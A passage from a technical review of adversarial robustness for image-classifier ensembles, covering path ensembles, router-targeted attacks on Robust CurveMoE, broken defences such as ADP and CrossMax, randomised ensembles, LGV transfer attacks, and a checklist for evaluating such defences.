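| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| | ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

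Robust CurveMoE is best in every column, and its accuracies under all three norms together are 2.37 and 2.13 points higher than ERMC's. Using experts in five layers instead of three raised these accuracies further, to 19.45% and 42.93%, but using them in seven layers brought no more improvement.

The comparison doesn't test the claim that routing beats averaging. Zhang and Wang describe earlier curve methods as usually deploying a single network, and they don't say that their ERMC baseline averages several. The right control would have been to average the outputs of the same four networks. The mixture of experts also trains for another 50 epochs on CIFAR-100 after the curve is finished, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

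### Attacking the weakest expert

Routing lets an attacker target the router as well as the networks. Averaging reduces the influence of every network, strong or weak, but a router can let a weak one determine the output alone. Suppose three networks have margins of +3, +1 and −1 on a perturbed image. Their average is +1, so an ensemble classifies the image correctly. But if the perturbation also makes the router choose the third network, the system misclassifies the image.

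Zhang and Wang tested this with an ℓ∞ attack on the expert chosen for ℓ1 robustness. The attacker maximises

classification loss of the ℓ1 expert + 0.8 · (a term that rewards the router for choosing that expert)

The experiments varied the tolerance in the second construction step, which sets how far a candidate's lowest accuracy may fall below the best on the curve. A higher tolerance admits experts that are more specialised but less robust to attacks in other norms.

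| Dataset | Tolerance (points) | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | Attack on the ℓ1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| | 5 | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| | 10 | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| | 5 | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| | 10 | 47.53% | 15.67% |

On ImageNet-100, raising the tolerance from 2 to 10 appears to improve the defence by more than five points under AutoAttack, but accuracy under the targeted attack falls by more than half. A defender who tuned the system with AutoAttack alone would choose the most vulnerable version. AutoAttack probably misses the weakness because it follows the loss of the final output, and selecting a single top expert gives no gradient for switching to another.

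Zhang and Wang use these results to justify a tolerance of 2, but even at that setting the targeted attack is stronger than AutoAttack. If the last column gives the accuracy of the whole system, and the attack used the same ℓ∞ budget, then the system's accuracy under all three norms can't exceed 14.58% on CIFAR-100. ERMC, which has no router to attack, reaches 15.86%. On ImageNet-100 the limit would be 38.18%, so the system would lead ERMC by at most 0.7 points. A better attack might lower ERMC's accuracy too, but most of the advantage of routing could come from testing it with an attack that doesn't target the router.

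### Averaging weights instead

Averaging weights lets a defender avoid both the router and the extra computation of running several networks. *Self-ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (2022) averages the weights of earlier networks from a single adversarial training run. Despite the name, the result is one network, so an attacker has no weak member to target.

Model soups similarly average the weights of several related networks, typically ones fine-tuned from the same starting point. ERMC's two endpoints are related in this way, since ten epochs of retraining separate them, so directly averaging their weights would be an easy baseline to add.

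Averaging the weights of networks along a Bézier curve is less promising. The average of five networks evenly spaced between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7 consists of 27% of each endpoint and 46% of the bend, while the network at the curve's midpoint consists of 25% of each endpoint and 50% of the bend. Weight averaging would therefore produce almost the same network as choosing the midpoint. Any further gain from the ensemble of five has to come from combining the networks' outputs.

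### How far behind the best single networks

In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences tested with AutoAttack, the best single CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. That network is a WideResNet-94-16, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks a network of this design first. The five-network ERMC ensemble keeps 49.33% under attack, which is also below the 53.44% average of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took from the leaderboard.

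The comparison is unfair to ERMC because the leading network is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, and because the leaderboard figure covers only ℓ∞ attacks, whereas ERMC also defends against ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under AutoAttack, the ERMC ensemble reaches 49.33% ℓ∞ accuracy and 52.41% ℓ1 accuracy, compared with 46.02% and 10.45% for an ℓ∞-trained network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, the gap to the RobustBench leader is similar. The leader, trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images, has an ℓ∞ accuracy of 42.66%, compared with 19.71% for Robust CurveMoE.

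MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the leading CIFAR-10 network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust model. RobustBench ranks it second because a further attack, which computes gradients using a smooth substitute for the added operation, reduces its score to 73.10%. The router in Robust CurveMoE likewise looked helpful under AutoAttack but lost its advantage once an attack accounted for it.

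Bunzel also found that the robust CIFAR-10 models were still on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. Of all 98 models, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, came closest to the best ordinary network on clean images. This suggests that combining networks could also recover clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

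All of these results are for image classifiers. A language model reads discrete tokens, so an attacker replaces or inserts words and can't change each input value slightly. A defender would have to decide which changes to the text count as small before training a curve against them.

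## Attackers who know of the ensemble

In most tests of path ensembles, the attacker uses one leaked network and knows nothing about the others. An attacker who knows about the ensemble has better options. They can target the combined output directly if they have every member's weights. If they have only one member's weights, they can train that network a little further, collect a set of closely related networks, and use them to find perturbations that also fool the hidden members.

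### One function to attack

A white-box attacker can treat an ensemble that averages the outputs of M networks as one large network, because the averaging step is as differentiable as the rest. If member m gives the correct class a probability of pₘ and has its own loss Lₘ = −log pₘ, the gradient of the ensemble's loss is

∇L = Σ wₘ · ∇Lₘ, where wₘ = pₘ / (p₁ + … + p_M)

The weights wₘ are larger for members that the attack has not yet fooled. If three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 to the correct class, the first two each get 49.7% of the weight and the third, which is already fooled, gets 0.6%. PGD on the average therefore keeps concentrating on the members that still classify the input correctly. Each step takes M times as much computation as a step against one network, and diversity reduces the attack only to 1/√M of its strength even when the members' gradients are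 perpendicular.

Averaging raw scores instead of probabilities can make the attack easier, because scores have no upper limit. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 in two networks and trails by 7 in the third. The average lead is −0.33, so the attacker has fooled the ensemble by fooling only one of its three networks.

A majority vote has no useful gradient, but an attacker can replace it with an average of the networks' probabilities while computing the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues did this to EMPIR, an ensemble that takes a majority vote of one ordinary network and two with low-precision weights and activations. A hundred steps of PGD on the averaged probabilities reduced EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. They had expected to need a better loss, since an attack only has to fool two of the three networks, but this simple one was enough.

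Standard attacks can miss weaknesses in an ensemble. Yu, Gao and Xu report in *MORA* that recent strong attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer. Their attack changes how much weight each member gets.

### Combining weak defences

A natural hope is that several weak defences with different faults will cover for one another. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on three combinations:

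- **Feature squeezing** classifies an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much.
- **Specialists** adds networks that each know only some of the classes to one that knows them all, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.
- **Three detectors**, from unrelated papers, each look for adversarial images, and any one of them can reject an image.

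The attacker knew the whole defence and looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that got past it, starting from up to 100 test images in each dataset.

| Defence | Dataset | Average distortion, no defence | Average distortion, combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

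The combinations forced the attacker to change the images more, but He and colleagues judged the changes still small. Most of the benefit of feature squeezing came from reducing the colours. On MNIST, this alone raised the distortion to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, it gave a distortion of 0.945, higher than the combination did. The combination can require less distortion because it only checks whether its three answers are similar, so the copy with fewer colours doesn't have to be misclassified outright.

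The three detectors are the most useful case for judging path ensembles, because He and colleagues measured transfer between them. Adversarial examples made to evade one detector, which looks for unusual activations in the network's last hidden layer, evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Examples made to evade either of those two evaded the first detector more than 90% of the time and the remaining one about half the time. He and colleagues attribute the combination's weakness to this transfer. But some of the rates were low, and an attack on all three detectors at once still needed only 60% more distortion than an attack on the unprotected network. Low transfer between components therefore didn't prevent a joint attack. Networks from one path have much more in common than these detectors, which their designers built on different principles.

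### How ADP lost its robustness

ADP is closer to a path ensemble, since its members share an architecture and a training set. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members that agree on the right answer but differ in everything else. For each training image, they remove the correct class from each member's output, rescale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1, and put these vectors side by side in a matrix F. The diversity is

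det(Fᵀ · F)

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. If one of two networks puts its leftover probability on "dog" and the other on "ship", the diversity is 1. If both put it on "dog", it is 0. Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity and the entropy of the averaged output. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the optimum by itself, because each network can simply give the correct class all the probability. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes.

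One argument for diversity among the members' outputs is that it makes adversarial examples less likely to transfer between members, and so makes the whole ensemble more robust. This holds in some cases. Suppose an attack makes one member 90% sure of "dog" and another 90% sure of "ship", and both give the remaining 10% to the correct answer, "cat". If the third member is still certain of "cat", the averages are 40% for "cat" and 30% for each of the others, so the ensemble is right. If the first two had agreed on "dog", it would have been wrong. But an attacker who fools all three members doesn't need them to agree. The diversity term also acts only on outputs for training images and does not directly constrain input gradients, so it does not ensure that fooling all three is hard.

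The strongest ADP ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities in the published results. ADP appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network at ε = 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%), and PGD reduced accuracy less than the basic iterative method, which is the same attack without the random start.

The second oddity probably arose because the attacks had used ten steps of ε/10 each, which can move a pixel by ε at most. That is just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image, but not always from a random starting point. About half of the pixels then start on the opposite side of their original value from the edge they are moving towards, so they stop short of it. Tramèr and colleagues took the published weights and code and strengthened the attack in stages.

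| Attack on ADP, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the images that remain | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves towards the original along the edge of the correct class. PGD moves outwards from the original, so the two tend to fail on different images. Pang and colleagues had used seven attacks, but several were near copies of PGD and failed for the same reason. Taking more and larger PGD steps alone removed almost four fifths of the apparent robustness, without any new idea about how ADP works.

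Another ensemble in the same study failed for a different reason. Each of its networks makes a different yes-or-no prediction about the class, and the system chooses the class that best fits those predictions. Its reported accuracy was 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The attack behind the second figure must have failed, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The code took logarithms of numbers very close to zero, which ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and targeted each wrong class in turn, which reduced the accuracy at ε = 0.031 to below 5%.

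### Layers and resolutions as members

A recent defence repeated part of this history. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble mostly out of one network. Its members are the network's layers, which classify the image at several resolutions at once, and not samples from a path. The system works as follows:

1. Make four versions of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and add random noise and small shifts to each.
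2. Scale them all to the same size and feed them to a single ResNet as one stack.
3. Attach a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer, so that every layer gives its own answer.
4. Combine the answers with a rule called CrossMax.

The layers seemed promising as members because an attack on the final layer barely changed the earlier layers' predictions, which still matched the original object. CrossMax is meant to stop one overconfident member from dominating. It subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores, and takes the median or third-highest value for each class instead of the mean.

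The largest version combined three such systems from separate training runs. Without adversarial training, it was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100, where the best earlier defence reached 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised its accuracy to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

Some of the published results gave reasons for doubt. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. Combining copies of one network from its last three epochs raised accuracy from 41% to 68%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call somewhat surprising. Copies from the end of a run are usually very similar, as the two had found with Hu in 2019, so combining them shouldn't help so much. The method of combination also mattered more than it should have. The same ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks had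 22% accuracy at ε = 4/255 with CrossMax, 4% without its two subtractions, and 0% with the subtractions in reverse order. CrossMax might have made better use of the networks' differences, or it might just have made their gradients harder to follow, since a median passes on the gradient of only one or two members per class.

The second explanation was largely correct. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence mainly hid its gradients. The paper was the first version of the re-evaluation that brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down from 62% to 11%. In the corrected version, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 48% to 14%.

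The correction was necessary because the first version had a bug and reported accuracy near zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation could therefore grow by up to 8/255 per round, to a maximum of 160/255. Fort found the bug by measuring the perturbations, which had reached about 30/255 after four rounds (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, 2025). Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

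Fort then ran his own adaptive attack within the proper budget, on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The corrected 14% came from a different model, so the two results are compatible. If the true value is close to 20%, both accuracies are less than half of the original 48%. They are still notable for a system without adversarial training, though a better attack could lower them further.

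Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because the perturbation changes what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images with a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. This is a fair objection to the 8/255 budget on very small images, but two selected images aren't enough to tell how often perturbations change what people see. A better test would show people a random sample of attacked images and let them choose from all 100 labels.

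### Choosing a network at random

Instead of combining its networks, a defender can pick one at random for each image. Garipov and colleagues suggested doing this with networks from a curve, and Egyptian Mirrors relies on similar unpredictability. The attacker can respond by averaging gradients over many draws, which on a curve φ means computing

∇L ≈ (1/n) · [∇L(x, φ(t₁)) + … + ∇L(x, φ(tₙ))]

where t₁ to tₙ are random positions. This technique is called expectation over transformation. If the defender chooses from a fixed list, the attacker can compute the average exactly.

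Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that even an attack that follows the networks' averaged gradient can make choosing a network at random look much safer than it is. Suppose an image has two input values, both zero. Raising the first by 0.9 fools network A, and raising the second by 0.9 fools network B. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The averaged gradient leads halfway between the two directions, to (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither network, so the measured accuracy is 100%. But the perturbation (1, 0) is also within the budget and fools A, which lowers the accuracy to 50% if the system picks each network half the time.

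The ARC attack takes the networks one by one, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each network, it estimates the shortest step that would change its predicted label, combines this step with the perturbation so far, and keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Randomised ensemble | PGD on the average loss | ARC |
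|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-20 networks, the second trained on attacks against the first | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE | 43.4% | 14.9% |

A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.7% accuracy under PGD. The first ensemble thus seemed about 15 points better but was five points worse. It used its robust first network about 90% of the time, and under ARC the best policy was to use that network every time. The same pattern held for five architectures and four datasets.

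The DVERGE result shows that an ensemble can be vulnerable even when attacks transfer poorly between its networks. Each of the three networks correctly classified about 87% of the examples made against the others, so an attacker who targeted one network would fool the randomised ensemble only about 42% of the time. ARC fooled it far more often at 8/255 because it searched for perturbations that work on several networks together.

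With ten random restarts instead of one, the averaged PGD attack found perturbations with a higher average loss, but measured accuracy stayed at about 63%. The average loss can rise more when one network is very wrong than when two are narrowly wrong, even though the first case counts as only one error.

In the example with networks A and B, averaging their outputs would have been safer than choosing between them. The average is wrong only if the two changes add up to at least 1.8, and the attacker's budget allows a total of at most 1.41. With random choice, the attack only has to fool whichever network is picked.

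In theory, a randomised classifier can still beat any deterministic one, provided that no single perturbation fools most of its members and the attacker must commit to an image before the draw. The benefit shrinks with repeated attempts. If a perturbed image has a 20% chance of success each time, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. Randomisation therefore helps a defender who locks an account after one suspicious failure much more than one who allows unlimited retries.

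Switching networks at random can also slow down an attacker who lacks the weights and learns only from the system's answers. Such attacks often compare the scores of two nearly identical images, and the switching adds noise to the comparison. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, note earlier findings that randomness can hinder query-based attacks, and that even slight noise added to the image may be enough. The attacker can average repeated answers, but reducing the noise by a factor of ten takes 100 queries per measurement. A limit of 5,000 queries then allows only 50 measurements, far too few to estimate a gradient with 3,072 entries one at a time. Randomness gives no such protection against a transfer attacker, who needs no queries.

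### How weight-space samples help the attacker

The attacker can sample networks too. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) starts from one trained network and continues training it for five to ten epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saving its weights four times per epoch. For the paper's ResNet-50, this rate was half the initial rate of normal training, high enough for the weights to leave the immediate surroundings of the original solution. The procedure is much like the low-compute methods that defenders use to collect an ensemble from one training run.

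The attacker then runs iterated FGSM, using a different saved network at each step. Because each step needs the gradient of only one network, the attack is about as fast as an attack on a single model. Gubri and colleagues compared the attack with four established ways to improve transfer, alone and in combination, and it outperformed them by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points. The table shows the share of images that fooled four ImageNet classifiers when the attacker started from a ResNet-50.

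| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| The same network with random noise on its weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| One network with the average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| All the LGV networks in turn | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

The first column matters most for path ensembles, because their members share an architecture. The target in that column was a ResNet-50 that didn't even come from the same training run as the surrogate. A defender who tests an ensemble against plain PGD from one leaked member could measure a transfer rate of 45%, while an attacker with the same leaked network, some training data and enough compute for a few epochs of training could reach 95%.

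This seems to conflict with the defender's hope. If networks around one solution are diverse enough to protect an ensemble, attacking them should be hard, yet they make an attack stronger. Both effects are possible because each input gradient has a shared part and a part specific to its network. Averaging M gradients leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the specific parts, because they point in unrelated directions. If every gradient has length 1 and any two have a cosine of c, the cosine between the average and the gradient of a network that the attacker has never seen is

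c / √(c + (1 − c)/M)

| Cosine between two networks | Attack from 1 network | Attack from 10 | Attack from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

At c = 0.2, an attack from 40 networks has more than twice the first-order effect of an attack from one. Diversity protects the hidden members against a perturbation that follows one network's peculiarities, but an attacker with a collection of diverse networks can also tell which directions are peculiar to one network and which are common to all. The relative gain from averaging is largest when the networks are most diverse, although the attack then transfers least. As diversity increases, averaging stops helping the attacker only when c reaches zero.

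In real samples, networks collected around one solution also share some features that a network from another run lacks, and averaging can't remove those. This may be why LGV reached only 25% on Inception v3, whose architecture is quite different.

Gubri and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The networks they collect lie in a flatter region of weight space than the original. The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was 558 for the original network, 168 for individual LGV networks and 30 for the network with their average weights. They found that adversarial examples made on flatter surrogates also sit on broader peaks of the loss. A broad peak on the surrogate is more likely to overlap with a region of high loss on the target, even if the two loss surfaces are slightly shifted. Flatness can't be the full explanation, since a single LGV network was flatter than the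 original but still wasn't enough for a strong attack.

The directions in which the weights vary also matter. Gubri and colleagues took the deviations of one run's LGV networks from their average and added them to the average of a second, independent run. This surrogate beat one with random deviations by 8.6 points on average, but was 7.5 points worse than one with the second run's own deviations. Separate solutions therefore share some of the useful directions, so an attacker could learn something about networks elsewhere on the path by exploring around one leaked network.

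LGV was designed for ordinary targets, and such attacks may be less effective on robust ones. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested multi-surrogate transfer attacks in 17 settings, some with robust targets, and found that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder settings. A path between adversarially trained networks might therefore be less vulnerable to this kind of attacker, but a defender would have to test this.

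### Tests a path ensemble must pass

A claim of robustness has to specify what the attacker knows. For example, *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) reports a gain of 6 points for ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 against black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't have the weights. This isn't evidence of robustness against attackers who do. For a path ensemble, the strongest attacker should get both the whole path, including the weights that define the curve, and the rule for choosing and combining members.

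The transfer test should assume that one member has leaked. The attacker should start with plain PGD on that member, then collect LGV networks around it and try methods designed for transfer. The defender should repeat the test with each member leaked in turn, since a network near the middle of a curve may be a better surrogate than an endpoint.

The white-box test should attack the combined output end to end, replacing any vote or median that blocks the gradient with an average. The attacker should increase the step size and the number of steps and attempts until accuracy stops falling; the attack on ADP needed 250 steps instead of ten. If the system uses randomness, the attacker should average gradients over the random choices and also run an attack like ARC, which counts mistakes instead of following the average loss. If a router chooses the network, the attacker should try to steer images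 to the weakest one, as Zhang and Wang did with their own system.

Detecting gradient masking requires a separate attack that doesn't use the ensemble's gradients. A defence that spoils its gradients can stop a white-box attack and still fail against a black-box one, even though the black-box attacker has less information. Mahmood and colleagues describe a suitable adaptive attack, in which the attacker sends training images to the defended system, records its answers, trains a new network to imitate them, and attacks that network. They tested nine defences, including ADP, against attackers who lacked the weights, and seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. If such an attack beats the white-box attack on the same ensemble, the white-box result overstates the ensemble's robustness.

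Simple checks can catch many errors in the evaluation itself:

- Accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows, and should be no better than guessing at ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm.
- PGD with many steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM.
- The final perturbation, measured from the original image, should be within the budget.
- The test should use at least 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points.

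The third check would have caught the bug in the attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's system. Bugs can also favour the defender. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a published defence whose accuracy fell to 0% after he changed one line of the evaluation code. The defence paper's figures already contained signs that something was wrong. Publishing the weights and code lets other researchers find such errors, as they did with ADP.

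Even if an ensemble passes all these tests, its robustness might not come from sampling along the path. The defender should run the same attacks on the ensemble's best single member, on an equally large ensemble of independently trained networks, and on noisy copies of one network. A single adversarially trained network that uses as much computation per image as the whole ensemble is the hardest baseline to beat and the most relevant one for deciding what to deploy.
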